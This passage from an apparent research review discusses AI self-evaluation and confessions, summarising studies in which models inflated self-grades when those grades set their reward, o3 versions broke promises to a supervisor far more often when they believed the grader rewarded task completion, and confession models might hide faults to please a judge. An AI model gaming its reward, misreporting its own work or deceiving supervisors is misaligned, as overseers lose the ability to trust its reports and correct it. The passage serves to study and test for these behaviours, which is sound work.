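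The choice of training examples can shift this tendency. Adding model copies with harmless habits to the training reduced correct reports of misaligned habits in AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. The adapter may have become worse at recognising such habits, or its threshold for reporting them may have risen. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how the rate of false reports of misaligned habits changed.

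### When the reward depends on the report

A badly chosen reward can make a model's self-assessments worse. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, on three tasks. In one condition, the model graded its own answers and the grade was its reward. In another, it still graded its answers, but the reward came from an outside score. In a third, it gave no grade.

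Grade inflation here is the average self-grade minus the average accuracy, both on a scale from 0 to 1. For one-sentence news summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grades were the reward and about 0.55 when they had no effect. The 0.55 may overstate the models' ordinary overconfidence, because accuracy was measured by shared words with a reference summary, and a good summary can use different words. The difference between the two conditions is more reliable, but it reflects worse work as well as higher grades. Llama's accuracy was about 0.05 when it set its own reward, compared with 0.20 when the reward came from outside and it gave no grade.

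These figures measure bias. Africa and Ting did not report resolution, meaning whether better answers still got higher grades. But if a model gives nearly every answer top marks, its grades can do little to separate good answers from bad ones. Mistral inflated its grades while getting about 75% of its arithmetic problems right, and top marks for every answer would not help anyone find the roughly 25% it got wrong.

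Confession training avoids this problem because a separate judge scores the confession, and calling an answer good does not raise the reward for that answer. *ShallowDefend* is more vulnerable to it because it makes the model's own safety decision part of the reward. Anyone using that method should check whether the model calls more of its harmful answers safe as training goes on.

Using a separate judge may not be enough if the model learns to please the judge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. The versions were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's attempts and training strengthens whatever scores well. Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader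 rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the two preferences were swapped.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, on a task it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
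|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. A second test, about falsifying records, gave a similar result.

Højmark and colleagues' result suggests a problem for confessions, although they did not ask the models to report on their own behaviour. A model that has learned to please graders would confess whenever it believed the judge rewarded honesty. During training, its confessions could be as accurate as an honest model's, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate. The difference would appear only when the model believed its reader wanted it to report no misbehaviour, as it might if it thought a confession would delay its release.

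The same method could test for this. Researchers would give one copy of a model documents saying that the confession judge rewards admissions, and another copy documents saying that the judge rewards clean reports. Both copies would then report on the same set of harmful and harmless outputs. An honest model should give the same reports in both cases. A model that tailors its reports to the judge would hide real faults in the second case and might invent faults in the first, so the researchers would need to count false confessions as well as false denials.
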